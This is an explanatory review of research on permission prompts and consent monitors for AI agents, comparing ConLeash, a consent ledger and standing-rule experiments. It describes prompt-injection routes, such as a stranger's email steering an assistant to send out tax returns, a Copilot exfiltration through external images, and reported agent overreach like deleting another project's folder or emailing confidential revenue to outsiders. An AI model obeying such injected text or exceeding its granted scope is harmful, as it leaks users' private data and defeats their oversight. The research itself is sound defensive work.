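The researchers call these four items a boundary. An approved boundary covers a new call only if it covers all four of the call's items. Approval for a folder covers the files inside it, and approval to read and write also covers a call that only reads. If any item isn't covered, the user gets an approval prompt.

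Suppose the household's owner has let the assistant read ordinary files in a folder called Boiler and use them in the conversation. ConLeash would treat later calls like this:

| The assistant tries to | Source | Destination | Sensitivity | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another file in Boiler | Within | Within | Within | Within | Goes ahead |
| Read a tax return | Outside | Within | Outside | Within | Asks the owner |
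| Delete an old guarantee from Boiler | Within | Within | Within | Outside | Asks the owner |
| Email the guarantee to a plumber | Within | Outside | Within | Outside | Asks the owner |

An ordinary permission for a file tool might have covered the first three. If several approved or forbidden boundaries cover the same call, the narrowest one applies. If equally narrow ones conflict, the owner gets a prompt. The owner can also set absolute rules in plain language, such as "never send tax returns to anyone". ConLeash translates these into formal rules that no later approval can override.

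ConLeash handles combinations by tracking sensitivity from step to step. If the assistant compresses the tax returns, the archive becomes sensitive too, so a rule against sending sensitive files stops the assistant from sending it. ConLeash treats the output of any program the agent runs as sensitive because it can't predict what the program will do. Its record is simpler than the Ledger's lineage because it shows that the archive is sensitive but not which documents made it so, which leaves less to tell the owner.

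Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, written mostly by a language model for 13 real MCP servers. ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It caught every step that went beyond an approved boundary and about 96% of those that broke an absolute rule. Some of the violations it missed involved rules that its formal language can't express, such as a rule against inviting people from outside the company to a meeting.

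These scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers worked out the right answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The benchmark mainly tests whether the language model fills in the four items consistently, and doesn't show whether the boundaries match what people would object to. Accuracy was also lower when an agent used several servers, which is where combinations matter most. ConLeash got every step right in 82.6% of those sequences, compared with 96.1% of the sequences that used one server.

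A second test used 50 real work sessions from six software developers. The researchers labeled 291 of the 1,435 tool calls as going beyond what the developer had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of them (95.5%), and Claude Code's automated check stopped six. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and Claude Code's check allowed it as an ordinary file operation. The comparison is lopsided, as the researchers acknowledge, because Claude Code's check looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. Most calls that cross a boundary do no harm. About a fifth of all calls crossed one, so a user who had to approve each of them would be interrupted often.

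ConLeash is also slow. Comparing a call with the rules takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the language model takes 4.69 seconds to fill in the four items for each call. A task with a dozen tool calls would take nearly a minute longer. The researchers expect that saving earlier results would remove most of the delay.

### What the software has to go on when the user decides

The four systems run at different moments, so they have different information when the user has to choose.

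| System | When it runs | What it has to go on | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillReact | When the user adds a skill | The text and code of every installed skill | The task, the data and the model's behavior |
| Yan's mapper | When the agent discovers a tool | The tool's name, description and input format | The details of any particular call |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | Before an action with outside consequences | The user's restriction and a record of earlier steps | Anything the recorder missed |
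| ConLeash | Before every tool call | The details of the call and the user's earlier approvals | Restrictions the user never expressed |

Analyzing a permission when it is granted tends to overstate the danger, because the analysis has to cover everything the agent might ever do. When the owner connects the documents folder, software could correctly warn that the assistant will be able to send any document in it to anyone. The warning would be the same even if all the assistant did for the next five years was send leases to landlords. SkillReact's false matches add to this overstatement, and better scanning would reduce only the false matches.

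Analysis during use can be much more specific. When the assistant is about to send a message, the software can identify the document and the recipient, and may be able to show that a stranger's email came just before the request. By then, however, the assistant has already read the document. The owner has also been waiting for the task to finish, and may have to start again if they refuse.

A monitor can even act too late to prevent the harm. It has to identify which actions have outside consequences, and in the attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork the damaging step looked like a message from the agent to its own user. A monitor would have checked that message only if someone had listed external images as a way for data to leave.

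The early warning is more useful for choices that are easy to make at the start and awkward to change later, such as whether to connect the whole documents folder or only the part with the boiler papers. Connecting a smaller folder also makes the later analysis easier, because the monitor has fewer sensitive documents to track and fewer reasons to interrupt.

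## Ways of putting combined reach into words

Suppose software has correctly worked out that a stranger's email could lead the household assistant to send out the family's tax return. It still has to tell the owner, who may give the message only a few seconds. Here are six forms the message could take, with invented wording:

| Form | What the owner might see |
|---|---|
| Permission list | Read email. Open documents. Browse the web. Send messages. |
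| Risk score | Risk: 8 out of 10 |
| Consequence categories | Privacy: high. Money: medium. Lost files: low. |
| Scenario | A stranger's email could cause your tax return to be sent out. |
| Example from the owner's data | The assistant could send this to anyone: "Tax return 2025.pdf" |
| Diagram | Stranger's email → assistant → tax return → message to stranger |

Researchers tried several of these forms on phone and cloud apps long before people had AI agents. Some worked much better than others, but mainly in experiments that directed people's attention to the message.

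### Permission lists

An owner can check a permission list against the settings line by line, and it contains no guesses about what might happen. But the owner has to work out what the permissions do together. The list doesn't show that reading email lets strangers influence the assistant, or that sending messages is riskier once the assistant can open documents. Gates, Li and colleagues also object, in *Generating Summary Risk Scores for Mobile Applications*, that Android's lists described each app "stand-alone", so people had nothing to compare it with.

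An obvious improvement is to mark the permissions an app doesn't need. Harkous, Rahman and colleagues (2016), in *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart*, tested this with apps that work on Google Drive files. Of the 100 such apps they had reviewed, 64 requested more access than they needed. A PDF converter that needs one file might request access to the whole Drive, including the user's photos and music.

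The researchers recruited 210 people, mainly through a university mailing list, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In a series of tasks, such as choosing an app to extract ZIP files, each person saw the app's permission screen and answered either "Permissions are too invasive" or "I'm OK with these permissions". The group that saw a copy of Google's ordinary screen accepted the permissions 39% of the time, compared with 42% for a group whose screen separated needed permissions from unneeded ones. The difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that the labels deterred anyone. Perhaps people learn something about the developer from the word "unneeded", but nothing about what could happen to them.

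A list can also make a permission sound more harmless than it is. Some Drive apps ask only for "metadata", such as file names and dates. Harkous and colleagues used software to infer 200 people's interests from their file names alone, then from the files' contents. Of the broad topics inferred from the names, 78% were among the person's five main topics inferred from the contents.

### Scores and categories

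A risk score can reflect a combination of permissions if its formula accounts for combinations. For example, the household assistant's score might jump when the owner adds message-sending to file access. But the owner couldn't tell from the number why it jumped, and so wouldn't know which permission to give up. Removing web browsing might leave the score unchanged, because the assistant could still read strangers' emails and reply to them.

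In *Effective Risk Communication for Android Apps*, Gates, Chen and colleagues tested summary scores in three studies. In one, people recruited online chose between two apps, and those who saw a risk score were more likely to choose the lower-risk app. In a laboratory study, people decided in under a second whether to install an app, and responded faster to a "safety" score than to a "risk" score. In the third study, people again chose between apps, and the safety score did slightly better than the risk score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The headline of Campus Technology's *For Mobile Users, Positive Safety Messages More Effective Than Security Warnings* (2014) suggests stronger support for positive wording than this.

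Scores work well for choosing between similar apps because people can compare the numbers. An owner with one assistant has no second score to compare, unless the software scores different settings, such as connecting the whole documents folder or only the boiler papers.

A score can also be the top layer of a fuller explanation. Chen, Gates and colleagues (2015), in *Effective risk communication for end users*, describe a design whose top layer is a summary, such as the words "High Risk" or a row of filled circles. Moore, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Display of Major Risk Categories for Android Apps*, tested a middle layer with separate scores for personal privacy, device stability and monetary loss. People chose an app less often when its score in any category was worse, and the effect depended on which risks they said concerned them. Whether the scores were arranged vertically or horizontally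 made no difference.

Categories can include results that are not listed in any permission. If an assistant could get into its owner's shopping account through email, the right category would be "Money". But the owner couldn't tell from "Money: medium" how the assistant could spend anything, or whether the danger is a stranger's email or the assistant's own mistake.

### Scenarios

A scenario can show how the harm would happen. For example, "A stranger's email could make the agent send out your tax return" identifies an outsider, a document and a result. The owner can understand this without knowing the term "prompt injection" or remembering which permissions are involved.

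However, one scenario covers only one route. The household assistant reads text from outsiders in two places, email and the web. It can find private information in two places, the mailbox and the documents folder, and it can send information out in two ways, through messages and web addresses. That makes eight routes (2 × 2 × 2) for stealing data, not counting attacks that delete files or plant false information. An owner who reads about the tax return might disconnect the documents folder and assume the problem is solved, even though the mailbox is still exposed. Safari's warning about passwords may have had a similar effect in the browser-extension survey by Kariryaa and colleagues.

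The word "could" also does not show how likely an attack is to work. It is equally correct for an attack that works one time in ten and one that works one time in a million. The software may have no reliable figure to give instead.

### Examples from the user's own data

The other two groups in the experiment by Harkous and colleagues saw the screen that marked unneeded permissions, plus something from their own Drive. One group saw a random sample of what the app could reach, such as a photo or the opening lines of a document. The other saw something software had inferred from their files, such as the people they worked with most.

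| What the permission screen showed | How often people accepted the permissions |
|---|---|
| Google's ordinary list | 39% |
| Needed and unneeded permissions | 42% |
| The same, with a sample of the user's data | 22.6% |
| The same, with an inference from the user's data | 16.1% |

The most effective inference showed the faces that appeared most often in a person's photos, along with other things in them. People accepted the permissions only 8% of the time after seeing it. Inferences about relationships generally deterred people more than inferences about the user alone. Showing topics taken from someone's documents worked no better than quoting the documents, but showing which topics they shared with which people worked much better. This display combined two kinds of data, so it came closer to describing combined reach than any permission list did. It's unclear whether the combination deterred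 people or they were protecting their friends and colleagues.

Every app in the experiment requested some access it didn't need, so the researchers could count every refusal as a success. The results don't show whether people would have accepted an app that requested only what it needed. The recruitment material also mentioned privacy, and the researchers removed ratings and reviews from the app store they built. People would probably accept more apps in ordinary use, though the personal examples might still have an advantage.

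Harbach (2014), in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, tested an Android permission screen that replaced the system's general descriptions with specific ones and added personal examples. Beside the permission to change stored files, for instance, it showed the user's photos one after another and warned that the app could delete them. For each of six purposes, people could install an app that requested few permissions, a similar one that requested more, or neither.

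In the laboratory, 36 people used the system on their own phones. Those with personal examples chose "neither" more often for all six purposes, though the results were statistically significant for only three. Another 332 people took part online, where they chose apps for a fictional friend called John and the examples came from his invented data. Averaged over the six purposes, the online results were:

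| Choice | Android's standard screen | Screen with examples |
|---|---|---|
| The app with more permissions | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| The app with fewer permissions | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Neither | 7.4% | 21.2% |

The examples turned people away from the more demanding apps, and on average nearly all of the shift was to choosing "neither". But the examples didn't simply frighten people into refusing everything. The share choosing Tetrity, an app that requested no permissions, rose from 49% to 68%. People also kept choosing a weather app that requested little beyond their location, and several commented that the request made sense.

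About a third of the online participants who saw examples gave the highest possible rating for fear that John would lose personal data, against 8% of those who saw the standard screen. People who saw examples also spent longer on the permission screen, with a median of 5.3 seconds instead of 2.5. Harbach acknowledges that a warning may lose its effect if its most extreme examples never come true. The new screen also had slightly larger headings and different descriptions, so the examples may not account for the whole effect.

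The screen still dealt with permissions one at a time. It might show three of the user's contacts and, elsewhere, a warning that network access could let an app upload private information, but it included no warning that the app could upload those contacts. A message about an agent could connect the two permissions by naming a real file and adding that the agent could send it to anyone.

However, software has to read the user's files before it can choose a real one as an example. Harkous and colleagues' tool needed full access to a person's Drive before it could warn them about other apps with full access. They suggest that the storage provider could do this instead, since it already has the data. In the household's case, the mail provider could show an example on its own authorization screen before the agent's maker received anything. An example can also reveal secrets to anyone looking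 at the screen, so Harbach suggests letting people hide the examples until they press a button.

### Diagrams

A diagram can cover more than one scenario. All eight routes in the household would fit in a diagram with the assistant in the middle and six labels around it. The owner could see that removing one of the two ways out would close half the routes. The diagram would be harder to read with twenty tools, and it wouldn't show which routes were likely. People might also think an arrow showed something that had already happened.

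Hossain and colleagues suggest a different use for diagrams: showing where an attachment came from after an agent has copied data through several files. A single sentence may be too compressed to explain this, so they propose a small picture of the attachment's lineage or a step-by-step account. For example, arrows could lead from a tax return to a summary, then to an archive, then to an email. Because this diagram would show what the agent had done, it would suit an approval prompt better than a screen for granting permissions.

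Pictures aren't always easier to take in. The icons in the Facebook study by Tam, Reeder and Schechter were popular but no more memorable than text.

### Why simpler wording may change nothing

Better wording sometimes has no visible effect. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, had a market research firm ask people about risky sexual behavior. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the survey was presented as part of an effort to develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Each person saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, except for a control group, which saw a blank screen. The versions ranged from following none of the recommended practices, such as clear titles and concrete examples, to following all of them.

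The policy was alarming because it stated that the survey's operators would sell the answers and give them to insurance companies. Yet simplifying it had "little or no effect" on how well people understood it, what they were willing to reveal or what rights they thought they had. People were satisfied with the policy, even those who had seen a blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that disclosures don't work, so the two researchers circulated a draft before collecting the data, in case readers suspected them of finding what they wanted.

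Ben-Shahar's testimony to the US Congress, *The Failure of Transparency* (2017), gave several reasons for results like this. People don't read disclosures, and ignoring them is rational because there are so many. By one estimate, a typical person would need 76 full days a year to read all their privacy notices. A complete notice is too long, but shortening it may leave out a risk that matters, and doesn't help much if people have learned to skip all notices. Even a box modeled on a nutrition label did not change behavior in the research.

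There is good evidence that few people read software license agreements. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019) cites a study of more than 90,000 American households in which only one or two of every thousand people shopping for software opened the license agreement. Reading the terms may not be enough either. The University of Chicago Law School describes an experiment in which Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler had 1,441 people read either vague or explicit extracts from privacy policies about face recognition on Facebook and automated analysis of Gmail. The participants appeared to read closely, but those who saw vague wording were as likely as those who saw explicit wording to think they had agreed to the practices. Participants seem to have relied on what they already believed companies were allowed to do.

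These results are hard to reconcile with the large effects of personal examples, unless attention explains much of the difference. Ben-Shahar and Chilton showed their notice to people who were there to take a survey about something else, while Harkous and colleagues asked people directly whether an app's permissions were too invasive. An agent's owner is probably somewhere in between, since they have to answer an approval prompt but mainly want the task finished. Even when Harkous and colleagues had people judge the permissions, labeling some of them "unneeded" had no effect, so attention helps only if the message contains something people care about.

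The position of a message also affects how well people remember it. Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler (2021), in *Bolder is Better*, asked 2,274 people to try a fictional fitness app, supposedly to give feedback on it. The app's privacy notices totaled fewer than 60 words. Some people could reach them only through a link, while others saw them on a separate screen or beside the features they described. People remembered the notices better when they didn't have to click, especially if the notices described risky practices, such as leaving the microphone on after the user closed the app. The experiment tested only memory, so it doesn't show that people made better choices.

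In *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, Svirsky (2018) offered people taking an online survey an extra 50 cents for sharing their Facebook profile. When the screen stated this trade-off directly, 67% kept their profile private. Another group saw the two payments but had to click a button to find out which one required the profile. The click was free and revealed only the words "high privacy" or "low privacy", but 56% didn't click, and only 40% kept their profile private when doing so cost 50 cents. Some people who would pay for privacy apparently preferred not to know that they were giving it up.

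Svirsky concludes that giving people more information is a doubtful basis for privacy law. The result is also a reason for designers of permission screens to state the consequence beside the buttons, because people can easily avoid it if it is behind a "Learn more" link.

The timing of a warning may matter less than it seems if people can still easily change their minds. Harbach's examples appeared after people had chosen an app and pressed "Install", but going back took only one tap. People also need an acceptable alternative. If the only alternative to connecting the documents folder is doing without the assistant, even an owner who understands the danger may accept it. A button that connects only the boiler papers gives the owner a practical reason to read the warning.

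### The four principles of the Cumulative Consent Ledger

The system built by Hossain and colleagues combines several of these ideas in an approval prompt. In the invoice case, where the user wanted the auditor to get "summary totals only", the screen follows four principles:

1. **Restate the user's restriction.** The prompt quotes "summary totals only" exactly, so the user doesn't have to remember it.
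2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the software's own record, because the agent's description could be wrong. If any of them changes after the user has looked, the software has to check the action again.
3. **State the joint consequence.** A statement above the buttons connects the attachment's history with what is about to happen to it.
4. **Link each claim to evidence.** The user can open the recorded steps behind the statement, and the screen shows where the record has gaps.

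The joint consequence begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." A second sentence adds that sending the attachment would transfer it to the approved auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the user has to compare the statement with the restriction. That kept the researchers' experiment fair, because the other screen, a log of the same facts in time order, included no verdict either. A real product could state more directly whether sending the attachment would break the restriction.

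The sentence about raw rows is less informative than it looks, because it would also be true of proper summary totals. "This file contains individual invoices" would be clearer, but it would be false if the agent had only added up the amounts. The user has to open the evidence to see that the agent selected individual rows rather than totals, so the fourth principle is essential.

If a consequence statement presents the wrong history as fact, users may trust it and approve an action they would have questioned without the statement. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries. In their own study, which used correct summaries, people with this screen approved somewhat fewer unsafe requests than people with the log, but the difference was uncertain.

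Only some of the four principles apply when someone is granting a permission, because there is no exact action to show yet and the owner may not have stated any restriction. The software can still describe what the combination would make possible and list the permissions and settings that contribute to it.

### Three summaries for the household assistant

The following summaries could appear when the owner is about to connect the documents folder. They are illustrations, not tested texts.

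| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Permission list | This assistant can read your email, open your documents folder, browse the web and send messages. | 16 |
| Worst case | This assistant could send your tax returns, passport scan and private email to criminals. | 14 |
| Conditional scenario | Anyone can email you. If an email contains hidden instructions and the assistant follows them, it could send the sender files from your documents folder, such as your tax returns. You can lower this risk by connecting only the folders it needs. | 42 |

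The permission list is accurate, causes no alarm, and is short enough to read at a glance. But it presents reading email only as something the assistant does for the owner, so an owner could understand the whole list without realizing that strangers can influence the assistant through the mailbox.

The worst-case description is the shortest, and it does describe a combination, but it is true only in the sense that the permissions allow it. It leaves out what would have to go wrong, so the owner might think that the assistant's maker works with criminals. It is the most alarming of the three, yet the same warning would apply to nearly every useful assistant. If the assistant could also get into the family's shopping account, the outcome described would not be the worst one possible.

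The conditional scenario is the best of the three for this decision, because it explains how the danger arises and offers a safer choice that the owner can make immediately. The alarm it causes is also more proportionate, since the harm depends on two things going wrong. But at 42 words it is nearly three times as long as the list, and many people would stop reading before the last sentence. A shorter version could name the tax returns beside the buttons and put the advice on a button labelled "Connect only the boiler folder".

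The scenario is also the easiest to get wrong. If the owner has set message-sending to "Always ask", the scenario should mention that the owner would first have to approve the message. The software would need to verify that the folder contains tax returns. The scenario should also say "lower this risk" rather than "prevent this", which would be false if the returns were also in the mailbox.

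## Experiments on consequence statements and agent approvals

A test of the conditional scenario would be easy to design. Participants with no technical training would be about to connect a documents folder to an agent that can already read their email and send messages. Some would see the ordinary permission list, and others a summary of what the agent could do with all its permissions together. The researchers would then compare what the two groups connected. As of early December 2026, a search finds no such experiment.

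Three studies come close to testing how to tell non-expert users, when they grant permissions, what those permissions allow in combination. Hossain and colleagues tested a consequence statement, a plain sentence about what an action or a set of permissions would lead to. Their statement described a combination, but people saw it when an agent was about to act, not when they were granting permissions. Yan had people without software backgrounds make choices in advance, but only about one kind of action at a time. Li and colleagues asked whether people had expected what "Always Allow" permitted, but more than half of their 16 participants used AI assistants every day.

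### Four screens for the same request

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the requests were harmless, and six would have broken a restriction set by the user. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and the longest had 12 steps.

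Twenty people used each of four screens. The invoice case shows how the screens differed. In this case, the user wants an auditor to get "summary totals only", but the agent asks to send a file of raw invoice rows.

- The ordinary prompt has a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt adds the exact inputs, such as the file name and the recipient.
- The log adds the user's restriction and a list of everything the agent has done, in time order. One entry records that the agent selected raw rows.
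- The Ledger screen has the same facts as the log, but connects them with the joint consequence statement about the attachment's history.

None of the screens told people whether the request broke the restriction.

| | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, out of 120 | 66 (55.0%) | 52 (43.3%) | 39 (32.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate requests approved, out of 120 | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
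| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload rating (higher means harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

The unsafe approval rate, the share of forbidden requests that people approved, was about 31 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the ordinary prompt. Moving from the ordinary prompt to the log accounted for more than 22 of those points, so most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the rest came from connecting the facts for them.

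Some of the improvement may have come simply from reminding reviewers of the user's restriction. The ordinary and detailed prompts did not show it, so reviewers had nothing on the screen to compare the request with. An owner supervising their own agent would have written the restriction, although they might have forgotten it by the time the prompt appeared. The log added both the restriction and the history, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

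### What the joint statement added

The log and the Ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of arranging those facts differently. After adjusting for task type, task length, request order, and differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the Ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true difference under their statistical model, runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The best guess is that the Ledger helps, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slight harm.

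The interval is wide because only 40 people used the two screens. Each judged six unsafe requests, but a careless reviewer is likely to be careless about all six, so these 240 decisions provide less information than decisions from 240 different people would.

A screen can also lower unsafe approvals by making people refuse everything. People refused 10 of the 120 legitimate requests with the ordinary prompt, 15 with the log and 17 with the Ledger. After adjustment, the legitimate approval rate was only 1.7 points lower with the Ledger than with the log, but the interval runs from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Hossain and colleagues therefore don't claim that the Ledger keeps any loss of legitimate approvals within five points.

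After adjustment, comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the Ledger than with the log, but the interval again included zero (−4.1 to 14.8). The clearest difference was in speed, as people decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11.0). Ledger users still took twice as long as people with the ordinary prompt, and they found the work about as demanding as log users did.

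People's confidence also matched their accuracy better. The researchers measured this with a score on which 0 is perfect and always claiming to be 50% sure gets 0.25. People with the ordinary prompt scored 0.210, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The score was 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the Ledger.

Besides adding a joint statement, the Ledger screen differed from the log by putting the user's restriction at the top, showing the pending action on its own card and highlighting the steps that mattered. Any of these changes might have helped people reject violations. If the joint statement were the main reason for the improvement, the Ledger should have helped most with violations that depended on earlier steps. People approved 22 of 80 such requests with the Ledger and 29 of 80 with the log, a difference of about 9 percentage points. For violations visible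 in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient, they approved 7 of 40 with the Ledger and 10 of 40 with the log, a difference of 7.5 points. The gain was nearly as large when there was no combination to explain. With so few decisions this is only weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the joint statement helped more than the rest of the layout.

The Ledger made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, as when data passes through more than one file before the agent sends it. People approved 7 of 30 with each screen. The researchers suggest a diagram for long chains because of this result. However, 7 of 30 is about the same as the Ledger's overall rate, so people using it didn't find these requests unusually hard. People using the log approved a smaller share of these violations than of others, which could easily be chance. In the longest tasks, with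 12 steps, the Ledger looked better, with 13 of 60 violations approved against 20 of 60 with the log.

### How far the invoice experiment carries over

The volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were malicious. An owner waiting for a plumber's reply is less attentive and may see hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. They say little about who the volunteers were, so the results may not apply to non-experts. Every statement the volunteers saw was correct, so the experiment does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

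The largest difference is that nothing has happened yet when someone grants a permission. The Ledger's statement reports a recorded fact, but a summary shown when the household's owner connects the documents folder can only describe what the assistant could do later. People may give a possibility less weight than a fact. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that people approve fewer forbidden actions when the screen shows them the restriction and the relevant history.

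### Standing rules for a simulated day

Yan's experiment is more useful for learning about non-experts. In August 2026, Yan recruited US adults through UserTesting, an online service, and excluded people who worked in the software industry. After exclusions for reasons fixed in advance, 113 people remained. Each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes.

Everyone supervised the same scripted assistant through 18 actions on a day that included a trip. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading the user's recent bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

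The participants controlled the assistant in one of three ways:

- 34 people approved or refused every action.
- 44 people had an automatic reviewer. A language model had judged the actions before the study, and it allowed eight and passed ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions.
- 35 people first set four standing rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

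People with standing rules had the least protection, even though they had thought about limits before the assistant did anything. They blocked 39.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for people with the automatic reviewer and 59.6% for people who decided on every action. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went unblocked. They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the automatic reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

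The reason is that most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "Ask me first", 16 were "Never" and 10 were "Do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "Ask me first" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions (35 people times seven) triggered approval prompts, and people approved 133 of them, or 66.8%. Another 15 ran under "Do it automatically". The "Never" rules blocked the remaining 31, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks needed.

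People with standing rules had the highest approval rate for every one of the seven actions:

| Overreach action | Decided on every action | Automatic reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
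| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

Approving an overreach action is not always a mistake. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, which few travelers would mind, and some people may have wanted the insurance once the assistant mentioned it. Leaving out the airport call lowers all three approval rates, but the rate is still 61% for people with standing rules, compared with 32% for those who decided on every action.

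Some of the approvals look like changes of mind. Before the simulated day, participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, such as reading private messages that the user hadn't asked it to touch. In the group with standing rules, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts that concerned something to which they had earlier answered "Never". A person might have a good reason to reconsider when faced with a particular case, but Yan didn't ask for reasons.

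Standing rules reduced the number of prompts per person from 18 to 10.9. Including the time spent setting the rules, people saved about 13 seconds on average over the day, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. All three groups felt about equally in control of the assistant, so how in control people felt did not indicate how much overreach they blocked.

### Why the rule-setters approved more

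The approval rates in the table aren't strictly comparable. People who decided on every action saw all seven overreach actions, whereas people with standing rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "Ask me first". Someone who strongly objected to an assistant reading private messages could choose "Never" and drop out of the count, leaving the more relaxed people in it. This would raise the approval rate even if nobody's judgment had changed.

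It can't account for the whole gap, though. Even if everyone in this group would have refused every overreach action for which they saw no prompt, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, well above the 40% among people who decided on every action.

Yan also did not assign everyone at random. After randomly assigning people to the three groups, Yan recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone because it was smaller, and these later recruits might have differed from the rest. Among the first 100 submissions, before the extra recruitment, people with standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2). That comparison includes only 16 people with standing rules, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, but the extra recruits did not create it.

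The number of prompts doesn't explain the result well. People who see fewer prompts might treat each one differently, but people with the automatic reviewer saw about as many as people with standing rules and approved far less overreach. Perhaps people who had just told the assistant to ask first took each prompt as a sign that it was behaving, and relaxed, but the experiment didn't test this. The three designs differed in when people made decisions, what those decisions covered and which actions people were asked about, so Yan treats the result as a comparison of whole designs and leaves the cause open.

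### Categories of single actions

A category such as "spend money" describes the consequence of one action, and none of the four describes what the assistant could do with several permissions together. In the simulated day, the assistant asked to read private messages and to post publicly. Someone who allowed both gave it the means to publish the contents of those messages, but the rules treated the two permissions as unrelated, and no screen showed the connection.

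In the experiment, the assistant overreached on its own, so participants never had to consider that a stranger's email might have prompted a request. Everyone read the same descriptions of the actions, so the results don't show whether different wording would have led to better decisions.

The experiment, whose participants were much like the household's owner, shows that a choice made in advance may only postpone the decision. If a summary of combined reach alarmed an owner into choosing "Ask me first", the owner would still have to decide later, at a prompt they might well approve. A summary is more likely to limit the agent if it leads the owner to make a definite change, such as connecting a smaller folder.

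A summary might also help people choose between "Ask me first" and "Never". For private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "Ask me first" and 10 chose "Never". Nothing the user had asked for that day required private information, but people could not have known that when they set the rule. Yan suggests showing people typical actions that a rule would cover, with an estimate of how often it would lead to a prompt. Nobody has reported testing this.

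### What people expected "Always Allow" to permit

Li and colleagues' ConLeash system lets users limit a lasting permission, for instance to one folder. The researchers compared it with an ordinary prompt whose "Always Allow" button covers everything a tool can do.

The researchers recruited 16 people through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn and paid them $25 each for an hour. One researcher supervised every session over video. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the ordinary prompt, and the researchers varied which tasks and which screen came first. In most tasks, the agent did what the user had asked and then did something the user had not asked for. In one, it sent a project update to a client's engineers as requested, then emailed confidential revenue figures to two outsiders.

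People chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash let 41.9% of the agent's tool calls through without asking because an earlier choice already covered them. People felt more confident with ConLeash that the agent would stay within what they had intended (a median of 5 out of 5, compared with 3 for the ordinary prompt). Of the 16 people, 15 preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

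It is less clear whether people were safer. A permission limited to one folder is safer than one for the whole computer, but it allows more than a single approval, which is what people mostly gave with the ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues reply that single approvals offer little protection if nobody reads them, and only 3 of the 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully. This is plausible, but Li and colleagues report which buttons people chose, not how often they refused when the agent went too far, so there is no unsafe approval rate to compare with the other experiments.

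A researcher's supervision may also have affected people's choices. Before the tasks, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" in everyday life simply to make prompts stop, but in the study they rarely used the ordinary version of that button.

In three further tasks, participants wrote their own absolute rules and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules. It failed when a rule was too vague to translate, such as "don't touch my photos". A family might easily write that rule, but "touch" could mean deleting, sharing or even opening the photos.

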